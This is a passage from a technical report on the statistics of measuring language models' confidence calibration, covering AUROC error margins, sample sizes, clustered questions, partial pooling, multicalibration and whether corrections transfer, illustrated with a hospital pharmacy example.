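A model that is 95% accurate makes only about 12 errors in 250 questions. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so those 12 errors have to represent every mistake the model might make in that subject. Two or three unusual errors can therefore change the score a lot, even with 238 right answers.

### Errors set the limit

Hanley and McNeil (1982) derived an approximate standard error for AUROC, partly to help medical researchers plan sample sizes. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, due to the luck of which questions are in the test. For a true AUROC of $A$, with $n_1$ right and $n_0$ wrong answers:

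$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random right answers both have higher confidence than one wrong answer, and $Q_2$ the chance that one right answer has higher confidence than two wrong ones. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors either way. These are the results for a true AUROC of 0.75:

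| Errors | Questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 0.089 | 0.174 |
| 12 | 250 | 0.059 | 0.116 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.044 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

With 20 errors, going from 250 questions to 2,000 hardly narrows the margin. It takes more errors to do that.

These margins are somewhat optimistic. The formula assumes a particular distribution of confidence, and the result depends on which answers count as the cases to detect. Treating the errors as the cases, which is equally valid, raises the margin for 20 errors from 0.09 to 0.13. In the Atlas, seven cells (each one model's answers in one question group) have exactly 20 errors. Cacioli estimated their intervals by resampling the answers, and the margins range from about 0.06 to 0.145, with a median of 0.12.

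For a margin of 0.05, the formula requires about 65 errors, or 1,300 questions, if the model is 95% accurate. At 80% accuracy it requires more errors, about 89, but only 445 questions. Comparing subjects takes more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.65, an evaluator needs about 83 errors in each subject, or more than 1,600 questions per subject at 95% accuracy.

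### How noise mimics a pattern

Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.75 in all six subjects of a test, and it gets 20 of 250 questions wrong in each. The measured scores will still differ by chance. Each score has a standard error of 0.047, and the gap between the highest and lowest of six independent, normally distributed values averages 2.53 standard errors, or about 0.12 here. A typical result would be 0.81 in the best subject and 0.69 in the worst, and people could easily think of a reason for the gap even though it is due to chance.

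The worst subject looks worse than it is because the evaluator chose it for its low score. Each measured score is the true value plus some luck, and the lowest score usually includes bad luck. In this example, the worst subject's measured score is 0.06 below its true value on average. This bias shrinks when the subjects' true scores differ a lot, but it doesn't disappear. Subjects with few errors are also the most likely to rank first or last, because their scores vary the most.

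With these standard errors, a gap between two subjects chosen in advance is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 0.13. A gap between the best and worst of six subjects must exceed 0.19 to be significant. The gap between applied questions and formal reasoning for GPT-5.4, described at the start of this report, was 0.28. Given the Atlas's intervals for those two groups, the threshold is about 0.17, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It would probably be smaller on new questions, though.

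### What reproduces in the Atlas

Cacioli checked the Atlas's reliability by randomly splitting the questions into two halves and computing every score on each half. The models' overall AUROCs on the two halves correlated at 0.868. The wide range of models raises this correlation, because a model near 0.5 is easy to tell from one near 0.8 on both halves.

Individual models' subject profiles hardly reproduced. The median correlation between a model's six scores in one half and its six in the other was 0.157. Another run with more splits, summarised model by model, gave 0.076, and the correlation was positive for only 58% of the models. This is about what one would expect with so few errors. The median combination of model and subject has 20 errors, and 28 of the 198 combinations have fewer than ten.

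Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If $r$ is the correlation between halves, the estimated reliability of a test $k$ times as long as one half is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For the full Atlas test, $k$ is 2 and the reliability of a profile is 0.27. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for interpreting individual results, would require a $k$ of about 21, or roughly 16,000 questions per model. This is a rough extrapolation, and starting from 0.076 would more than double both numbers.

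Averages over many models are more consistent. Across all 33 models, applied questions had a higher mean AUROC than formal reasoning and natural science in both halves of all 50 splits. But the size of that lead in individual models correlated at only 0.249 between halves.

Cacioli also reran one model, Zhipu's GLM-5, three months after its first run stopped at 598 questions. The table compares the two runs on those 598 questions.

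| Question group | Errors, first run | Errors, rerun | AUROC, first run | AUROC, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 4 | 5 | 0.602 | 0.639 |
| Factual recall | 8 | 10 | 0.576 | 0.702 |
| Formal reasoning | 3 | 5 | 0.609 | 0.757 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 3 | 2 | 0.818 | 0.792 |
| Natural science | 3 | 4 | 0.555 | 0.709 |
| Social and moral | 14 | 12 | 0.790 | 0.777 |
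| All questions | 35 | 38 | 0.697 | 0.759 |

GLM-5 was unusual in the first run because its confidence was much more informative on humanities questions than on applied ones. The same gap appeared in the rerun, and the order of the six groups was similar (a correlation of 0.77, p = 0.07). This is weak confirmation because the rerun used the same questions and GLM-5 made largely the same mistakes, with the two runs agreeing on which answers were right 98.5% of the time. The humanities score was also based on three errors in the first run and two in the second. Although the mistakes were largely the same, the scores for formal reasoning and natural science rose by about 15 points. Only new humanities questions could show whether GLM-5's strength in that group is real.

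Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They call a model's performance on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy*, and its performance on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A hospital needs to know a model's generalized accuracy, because its staff won't ask the test questions. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience once per model after finding that the overall index barely changed over ten repeats. That is a good reason not to repeat the questions, but it doesn't show how much the score would change with different ones.

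### Sample sizes for rates

Error rates and hallucination rates are easier to plan for than AUROC. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error of a proportion $p$ from $n$ independent questions, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the desired margin $d$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a rate of 20% and a margin of 5 points, each subject needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 questions. A margin of 10 points requires 62 questions, and a margin of 3 points requires 683.

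The 246 refers to the denominator of the rate. An error rate requires 246 questions. A hallucination rate requires 246 questions that the model did not answer correctly, which takes about 2,460 questions if the model is 90% accurate. An error rate among answers above a confidence threshold requires 246 answers above that threshold.

This is why the public 10% of AA-Omniscience is too small for domain results, as Jackson and colleagues warn. A model with 60% accuracy would leave only about 40 public questions per domain without a correct answer, and a hallucination rate of 20% on those questions would have a margin of error of 12 points. In the full set, the margin would be about 4 points for a domain and about 10 for one of the 42 topics.

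The formula is unreliable when there are few errors. If a model makes no errors, the estimated standard error is zero and the result looks certain. Suppose a system shows only answers above a confidence threshold, and all 60 accepted answers in a subject are right. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^{60}$, which is 5% when $p$ is just under 5%. The result is therefore still compatible with one error in 20. By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after no errors in $n$ answers is about $3/n$. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 accepted answers without an error. If there is one error, the upper limit rises to about $4.7/n$.

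When there are a few errors, the Wilson interval is a good replacement for the usual one:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $z$ is 1.96. For 3 errors in 60 answers, the usual interval runs from −0.5% to 10.5%, and a negative error rate is impossible. The Wilson interval runs from 1.7% to 13.7%.

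Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals did well at every size they tried. Miller recommends the usual interval only for tests with many questions. A benchmark with thousands of questions can still have subjects with too few questions for that interval, and Bowyer and colleagues advise treating each part separately.

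*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate. It warns against resampling-based (bootstrap) intervals below 100 questions because most of them were too narrow in simulations. The simulations covered averages rather than AUROC, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's science interval in the Atlas is a similar case.

Any of these intervals would improve on common practice. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026. Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors.

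### Related questions count for less

All these sample sizes assume independent questions. If a pharmacist writes ten versions of one case, a model that misunderstands the case may get all ten wrong, and the evaluator has learnt about one misunderstanding rather than ten. For $n$ questions in clusters of $m$, the equivalent number of independent questions is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

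where $\rho$ measures how similar results are within a cluster, from 0 (no more alike than other questions) to 1 (identical).

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on accuracy. One test used school mathematics problems built from templates, with different names and numbers in each version. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when there were ten versions of each of ten templates. Here $\rho$ was about 0.74, so by the formula the second set was worth only about 13 independent problems. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a $\rho$ of about 0.04.

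*Clustered standard errors* correct for this after the test by including the correlation within each cluster in the calculation. Miller found that they were three times as large as the usual standard errors on a reading test with several questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the true margins are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones.

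The correction needs a reasonable number of clusters. When Qiu resampled whole clusters, the 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time with two software projects. Two projects are too few to show how much projects vary, so it is better to write questions about many different cases, with one or two versions of each. Miller shows that asking the same question several times reduces the noise in a model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions, so repeats are no substitute for more cases.

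### Dividing the questions between subjects

The hospital pharmacy from the earlier example has ten subjects, and cancer drugs make up 3% of its queries. If the pharmacists sampled questions in proportion to each subject's share of the log, they would need 8,200 in total to get 246 on cancer drugs. If they sampled 246 from each subject, they would need 2,460.

Equal allocation makes the overall score only slightly less precise, as long as the pharmacists weight each subject by its share of the log when they calculate the score. If the error rate is 20% in every subject, the margin of error on the overall rate is 1.7 points, compared with 1.6 for a proportional sample of the same size.

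Evaluators can also shift questions towards the more dangerous subjects. They need only a rough estimate for storage and supply, so 62 questions are enough. Moving the other 184 to cancer drugs narrows the margin of error there from 5 points to just under 4. An evaluator who cares about AUROC should instead allocate questions by how many errors the model is expected to make, which means asking more questions in the subjects it knows best.

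Using harder questions produces more errors from a test of the same size, but it changes what the test measures. Suppose 90% of real queries are routine and the model gets 99% of those right, while the other 10% are hard and it gets 60% right. A random sample of 250 would contain about 12 errors, while a test with 125 questions of each kind would contain about 51. But the second test's plain AUROC would describe a mix with far more hard questions than real queries contain. Its overconfidence figure would probably also be too high, since models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions.

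Weighting the answers back to the real mix removes the distortion, but part of the weighted score then depends on very few errors. Routine queries cause about 18% of the model's real errors, and the test will contain only one or two errors of this kind. The extra errors mainly improve knowledge of the hard questions. Reporting routine and hard questions separately makes this imbalance visible.

AA-Omniscience has this limitation by design because it leaves out easy questions. Jackson and colleagues say their grouping of models by knowledge and reliability may not hold for questions of a different difficulty. Evaluators also shouldn't rely on question writers to judge difficulty. In the NIST work, the writers' difficulty labels on expert science questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models.

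### Partial pooling

When a subject has few errors, its score can borrow information from the others. *Partial pooling* moves each subject's score towards the average, and moves the least certain scores the most. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the standard formula. If subject $s$ has measured score $x_s$ and standard error $\sigma_s$, $\mu$ is the mean over subjects and $\tau$ is the true spread between them, the new estimate is

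$$\hat\theta_s=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_s^2}\,(x_s-\mu)$$

For GPT-5.4 in the Atlas, the six AUROCs have a mean of 0.695 and a variance of 0.0108. Their average squared standard error, calculated from Cacioli's intervals, is 0.0047. Noise therefore accounts for a little over two-fifths of the variance, and the remaining 0.0062 is $\tau^2$.

| Question group | Errors | Measured AUROC | After partial pooling |
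|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 29 | 0.818 | 0.794 |
| Factual recall | 21 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Social and moral | 27 | 0.747 | 0.730 |
| Natural science | 28 | 0.649 | 0.665 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 11 | 0.640 | 0.679 |
| Formal reasoning | 41 | 0.539 | 0.578 |

The humanities score, which is based on only 11 errors, moves about 70% of the way to the mean and is no longer below the natural science score. The formal reasoning score moves a quarter of the way and is still clearly the worst. The gap between the best and worst scores falls from 0.28 to 0.22, which is probably closer to the true gap, though six scores give only a rough estimate of $\tau$.

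Mixed models, which Keller and colleagues recommend, do the same kind of pooling and can also estimate how hard each question is. They give narrower intervals but require more assumptions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used one to estimate how much a language model helped novices across five tasks.

Partial pooling has a serious drawback here because it can hide the failure the evaluator is trying to find. The formula assumes that subjects vary around a common level, so if the model's warnings are worthless in a subject with few questions, that subject's estimate will move towards a respectable average. The measured score and its error count should always appear beside the pooled estimate.

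### Many comparisons and a second test

Testing ten subjects against a standard, each at the 5% level, gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if every subject meets the standard. Comparing all ten with each other takes 45 tests, and testing more models or confidence signals multiplies that number. In the Atlas, eight of the 15 differences between groups were significant before the Holm correction and four afterwards.

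Arawjo found that more elaborate corrections, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure, detect more real differences when the comparisons share data, but recommends Romano–Wolf only with at least 30 questions. The easiest remedy is to make fewer comparisons, by naming in advance the few that could change a decision.

Any correction also makes real failures harder to detect, and in medicine a missed failure may do more harm than a false alarm. A second test on new questions works better than a very strict first test. Suppose the evaluator flags any subject with a measured AUROC below 0.70, with 20 errors in 250 questions as before. A subject with a true AUROC of 0.75 will be flagged about 15% of the time, so with six such subjects there is a 61% chance of flagging at least one. The chance that a given one fails both tests is only 2%. A subject with a true AUROC of 0.60 will fail the first test about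 95% of the time and both tests about 90% of the time.

The pharmacists should use the second result alone, because averaging it with the first would bring back some of the bad luck that got the subject flagged. They therefore need to reserve part of their budget, perhaps 250 questions for each of two subjects. They can't know in advance which two, so they should set the rules for writing those questions before they see any results. Otherwise, someone could aim the questions at mistakes the model has already made.

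## Finding overconfident regions without labels and correcting confidence locally

Testing by subject finds only the failures that follow subject boundaries. Wang and colleagues describe a failure that depends on how many correct answers a question has. As that number rises from one to two, four and six, models get more questions right but become less confident. A model may name a different correct answer each time, and methods based on sample agreement count this variation as uncertainty. The methods with the best calibration on single-answer questions failed on a realistic mix of questions. If a subject contains both single-answer and multiple-answer questions, its score would average over this difference.

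An evaluator who suspects such a difference can add a tag for it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a way to search for differences that nobody suspects. Their method still needs graded answers, but not labels that sort the questions into groups.

### Mapping the errors in confidence

The method starts from the *residual* of each answer, which is the outcome minus the confidence, $r_i = y_i - c_i$. A wrong answer at 80% confidence has a residual of −0.8, and a right one +0.2. One residual means little, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets a fifth of its answers at 80% wrong. The average over many similar questions is more useful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this average, as a function of the question $x$, the *miscalibration field*:

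$$\delta(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,y-c\mid x\,]$$

A negative value means that the model is overconfident on questions like $x$, and a positive value means that it is underconfident.

To estimate the field, the method has to decide which questions are alike. It takes the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a small neural network, $\phi$. The network turns each question into a point in a new space. The estimate for a question is then a weighted average of residuals from the training data, with nearby questions counting most:

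$$\hat\delta(x)=\frac{\sum_i K_i\,r_i}{\sum_i K_i},\qquad K_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose a question has three neighbours with residuals of −0.8, −0.7 and +0.2, and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The estimate is (−0.8 − 0.35 + 0.1)/2, or about −0.53. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

The network learns to place questions so that the average of $\hat\delta(x)^2$ is as large as possible. If a neighbourhood mixes overconfident and underconfident answers, their residuals cancel and the neighbourhood's estimate is near zero. Separating the two kinds makes the estimates larger in magnitude.

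Unfortunately, the network could also reach this goal by moving every training question far away from the others. Each estimate would then be the question's own residual, which is mostly noise. The method therefore adds up the weights around each question, $m_i=\sum_j K_{ij}$, and penalises totals below 20:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac1n\sum_i\hat\delta(x_i)^2+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_i\bigl[\max(0,\,20-m_i)\bigr]^2$$

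Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained the network on 80% of the data. They used another 10% to choose the values of $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ that gave the best Brier score after correcting confidence with the estimated field, and kept the last 10% for testing.

### What the search found

They first tried the method on their simulation of three clusters, in which opposite errors cancelled in the overall calibration plot. Without information about the clusters, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field. In a second simulation, the error rose and fell in waves, and the estimates were worst when the waves were both weak and close together. These tests are easy compared with language, because each simulated case had only two coordinates.

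The main study covered 12 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. It used MMLU, MMLU-Pro, the Indian medical exam questions in MedMCQA, and HH-RLHF, in which a model predicts which of two replies a person preferred. For each of the 48 model-dataset pairs, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar marked an overconfident and an underconfident region, where the estimated field was more than 0.05 from zero in either direction. They then compared the worse region's calibration error with the overall error, using a version of ECE that averages over neighbouring confidence levels instead of fixed groups.

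In 18 of the 48 pairings, the worse region's error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. The paper reports that this region holds 41% of test questions on average, but the sizes it lists for the same 18 pairings average 26%. Either way, most of these regions are too large to dismiss as a few odd questions. One exception is Gemma 3 1B on MMLU-Pro, whose region holds 0.7% of the test set, or about eight questions.

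Of the 18 pairings, seven come from HH-RLHF, six from MMLU, three from MedMCQA and two from MMLU-Pro. HH-RLHF tests whether a model can predict human preferences, not whether it knows that its own answer is right. The three MedMCQA pairings involve the study's three Llama models, so a hospital couldn't assume that another model has the same problem, or that it has none.

A search for the worst region will always find something, so the researchers tested whether noise could explain the gaps in six pairings. They shuffled the correctness labels in the training and validation data and repeated the whole search 20 times for each pairing. The real gap was larger than the average shuffled gap in all six. But for Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF, the shuffled data gave an average gap of 0.063, compared with a real gap of 0.135. A gap just above 0.06 is therefore weak evidence by itself, and seven of the 18 gaps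 are below 0.07. Repeating the search with different random starting points gave similar maps, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.98.

When the researchers plotted the MMLU-Pro results for Qwen3 8B, each region contained a mixture of subject categories. In several model families, the field varied more in larger models, perhaps because their abilities had improved unevenly.

The study used only base models, which have not been through post-training. Their confidence usually covers more of the scale than an assistant's does, which makes miscalibrated regions easier to see, so the results may not carry over to the assistants people use. The method also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, which rules out partly correct answers and long replies. It doesn't explain why a region is miscalibrated, so someone has to read the region's questions, look for a common feature, and test that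 idea on new questions. Commercial services rarely reveal a model's internal activity, so an evaluator using one would need another way to represent the questions, which the study didn't test.

### Multicalibration

If the evaluator can list the groups that matter, *multicalibration* gives a precise standard for them. Let $\mathcal G$ be a collection of groups, which may overlap, and let $g(x)=1$ if question $x$ belongs to group $g$. The gap in group $g$ at confidence level $p$ is

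$$\Delta_{p,g}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,y-c\mid c=p,\;g(x)=1\,]$$

Perfect multicalibration requires this gap to be zero for every group in $\mathcal G$ at every confidence level that occurs. No real model achieves this, so the usual version requires only that each group's average squared gap, multiplied by the group's share of all answers, be below a tolerance $\alpha$.

The standard correction works like this:

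1. Round every confidence to a fixed set of levels.
2. Stop if every group is within the tolerance.
3. Otherwise, take each combination of group and confidence level, and multiply its squared gap by its share of all answers.
4. Find the combination with the largest product and shift the confidence of its answers by the gap.
5. Round again and return to step 2.

The shifts are repeated because the groups overlap. Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives 80% confidence to all of 1,000 answers, and the pharmacists want its confidence to be calibrated overall, for answers about children, and for calculations. The answers about children have the largest product and are 55% accurate, so the first shift lowers the confidence of all of them to 55%.

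| Questions | Number | Accuracy | At the start | After shift 1 | After shift 2 | After shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, calculation | 100 | 40% | 80% | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| Children, other | 100 | 70% | 80% | 55% | 55% | 70% |
| Adults, calculation | 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Adults, other | 700 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Calculations at 55% confidence are now right only 40% of the time, so the second shift lowers their confidence. That leaves the other questions about children at 55%, but they are right 70% of the time, so the third shift raises their confidence. The Brier score falls from 0.190 to 0.173. On the data used for fitting, such shifts reduce the Brier score, apart from small rounding effects, and the procedure stops after fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds.

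Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced multicalibration in 2018, in research on fairness. A risk score can be right on average and still understate the risk for a minority. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), they showed that this kind of correction works on any predictor without increasing its squared error.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to four language models. Questions don't come with attributes such as age or sex, so the researchers grouped prompts by clustering similar ones or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it involved mathematics.

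They also changed the algorithm, because some combinations of group and confidence level contain so few answers that the original version fits noise. Their version corrects larger sets, such as all of a group's answers at or below a given confidence. It rescales confidence within a set instead of shifting it by a constant, and stops when the Brier score on separate data no longer improves.

The table shows the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy for some of the 16 MMLU topics, averaged over the models. The global correction fits two numbers to all the data. The group correction shifts the log-odds of confidence by a fixed amount for each group, so that the group's average confidence equals its accuracy.

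| Topic | Uncorrected | Global | Group | Original multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| History | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Mean of all 16 | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

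The improved algorithm has the lowest average gap, but the global correction achieves about 94% of that reduction, so these models' main fault was evidently common to most topics. The original algorithm did worse on average than the global correction, which fits the researchers' concern about noise. The global correction slightly widened the gaps for history and miscellaneous questions, which were the smallest to begin with.

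Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* after running multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. Models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated in each group too. Extra correction helped mainly with poorly calibrated models and with image and language data, where it reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The models had up to 90 million parameters and predicted outcomes such as income or whether a comment was toxic, so the study doesn't measure self-knowledge.

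Even then, a simpler method than multicalibration sometimes did as well. *Isotonic regression* replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed near that level. It keeps the answers in the same order and doesn't use groups. On toxic comments, it lowered the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the original multicalibration algorithm lowered it to 0.043. On product reviews, multicalibration did better, with a worst-group error of 0.047 compared with 0.078 for isotonic regression.

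Later work has tried to make multicalibration easier to use. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of its prediction models. Users list features, such as age and country, and decision trees search for combinations where the predictions are wrong. The current prediction is also a feature, so the trees can find errors that occur only at certain confidence levels. The software checks each round on separate data and makes no correction if the first round makes the predictions worse. With this check, ECE improved for 86% of more than 120 models. These tests didn't measure language models' confidence in their answers.

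*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies the repeated rounding of predictions as a remaining difficulty. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, a correction fitted to all the data left errors at high confidence in six MMLU topics, which is still the strongest recent argument for going beyond a global correction for language models.

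### One correction, one per subject, or a local one

| | One global correction | One per subject | Learned local correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it fits | One or two numbers | One or two numbers per subject | A small neural network |
| Graded answers | A few hundred | A few hundred per subject | About 12,000 to 193,000 per dataset in the study by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar |
| Opposite errors at the same confidence | Remain | Removed if they follow subject lines | Removed where the search finds them |
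| Main danger to good regions | Errors elsewhere distort them | Noise in small subjects | Fitting noise |

The figures in the first two columns follow from the sample sizes in the previous section. At 246 answers per estimate, measuring the gap separately at five confidence levels in each of ten subjects would take about 12,300 answers.

With fewer graded answers, correcting a subject's confidence can make its calibration worse. Suppose the confidence is 4 points too high and the evaluator has 60 graded answers at 80% accuracy. The estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so shifting confidence to match it replaces the 4-point error with a random error that is typically larger. A full shift helps, on average, only if the true gap is larger than the standard error. Partial pooling towards the global correction reduces this risk.

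Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared their local correction with isotonic regression and with temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences using one number. Both global methods improved overall calibration but often worsened it in regions that were already well calibrated. The local correction reduced error in the overconfident and underconfident regions and left the well-calibrated ones about the same. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest where the field varied most.

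That comparison somewhat favours the local method, because the same estimated field defined the regions and made the corrections. It also used datasets with far more graded answers than most evaluators have. For the pharmacy, I'd start with a global correction and add a subject-specific one only if that subject's remaining gap appears again on new questions. A learned correction becomes realistic once the service has thousands of graded answers.

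### Whether a correction transfers

A correction replaces each confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were right on one set of questions. That share may be different on another set. Suppose answers at 90% confidence are right 65% of the time on a hard law test, so the correction changes 90% to 65%. On an easier test, where answers at 90% confidence are right 88% of the time, the correction widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 2 points to 23.

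The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect corrections to transfer to other kinds of questions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate with a two-parameter formula and has a model rewrite the answer with suitable hedges. Its headline result, an improvement in calibration of up to 58%, is for questions from the same domain as those used for fitting. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also fitted and tested each correction on random parts of a single dataset. These results show that corrections work on new questions of the same kind, which is a much easier test than moving from exam questions to questions asked in a hospital.

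Older evidence is also discouraging. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor only on trivia, and it was badly calibrated on other tasks until they trained it on those tasks as well. Detommaso and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for prompts like those in the calibration data.

If correcting within subjects leaves confidence calibrated in every subject, it will stay calibrated when the mix of subjects changes, as long as the questions within each subject remain similar. Harder paediatric questions could still make it overconfident. The evaluator therefore needs some graded answers from the actual service before relying on a correction learned elsewhere.

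### Recalibration cannot create discrimination

A correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence can't improve AUROC, which depends only on that order. If confidence carries no information about which answers are right, accuracy is the same at every confidence level, and a perfect correction sets every answer's confidence to that accuracy. A threshold then accepts all of the answers or none.

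GPT-5.4's formal reasoning results in the Atlas come close to this. The model got about 84% of those questions right, with an AUROC of 0.54. If its confidence really was uninformative there, the best correction would give every answer 84%. A threshold of 80% would let all 41 errors through, and a threshold of 90% would reject all 209 right answers. (An AUROC of 0.5 can also arise when errors have both the highest and the lowest confidence. A correction that changes the order could use that pattern, but it would first have to show up reliably in new data.)

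The study by Detommaso and colleagues appears to contain a real example, on the mathematics problems in MathQA. They counted how often a confidence above or below 50% correctly indicated whether an answer was right. Correction raised this from 31% to 78%, but four of the five methods scored exactly 77.79%, with a Brier score of about 0.173. Giving every answer 22% confidence would produce both numbers if 22% of the answers were right, so the corrections had probably learnt only that most answers were wrong.

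A local correction can raise the pooled AUROC because it uses the question as well as the original confidence. In the pharmacy example, AUROC rises from 0.50, when every answer has 80% confidence, to 0.61 after the three shifts. All of the gain comes from distinguishing types of question. Among calculations for children, every answer has 40% confidence and AUROC is still 0.50, so a pharmacist knows to distrust the whole group but not which answers to check first. Ranking answers within the group requires a more informative signal or a better model.

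### Training only the weakest subject

Training might improve discrimination, and a subject-by-subject test seems to show which subjects to target. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested this idea on the tuned version of Llama 3 8B. An earlier test had ranked science as the model's weakest subject, so Cacioli trained the model on 651 science examples designed to raise its confidence in right answers. For comparison, Cacioli gave other copies the same amount of training on all subjects or on geography alone.

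The targeted training doubled the average difference in log-probability between right and wrong science answers, from 0.076 to 0.152, but didn't improve meta-d′, the planned measure of discrimination. Meta-d′ was 0.663 before training and 0.544 afterwards, compared with 0.585 in the copy trained on all subjects. The interval for the difference between the two trained copies ran from −0.46 to 0.42, so the experiment detected no advantage for either kind of training but could have missed a substantial one.

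Cacioli blames a change in number format. The original diagnosis used a *quantised* model, which stores its internal numbers with less precision to save memory, while the evaluation after training used the 16-bit version. To examine the effect, Cacioli gave both versions of the untrained model the same 3,000 questions. The table shows their AUROCs and *M-ratios*. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by a measure of the model's task performance. A value of 1 is supposed to mean that the model's confidence is as informative as its performance allows.

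| Subject | M-ratio, quantised | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, quantised | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

By M-ratio, arts goes from last to first, and each of the other subjects drops one place. By AUROC, the order stays the same, but the gap between the best and worst subjects shrinks from 9 points to 4. With only four subjects, two random rankings would be identical one time in 24.

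The change of format can't be the whole explanation, because the diagnosis had already failed to repeat before the format changed. In the same quantised format, science had the lowest M-ratio (0.79) in the original diagnosis but the highest (1.35) on these questions.

In the revised signal-detection paper, Cacioli later rejected using the M-ratio for open-ended questions like these because they lack the two alternatives that meta-d′ requires. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives means calculating the ratio's numerator and denominator from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio stays near 1 by construction. Departures from 1 mostly reflect whether confidence varies more among right answers or among wrong ones.

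The proposal to train only the weakest subject therefore hasn't had a fair test. A better test would choose the subject by AUROC, confirm the weakness on new questions and use the same number format throughout. The format also matters for corrections, since geography's AUROC differed by 4 points between the two versions of one model. An evaluator should fit and test any correction on the exact version that people will use.

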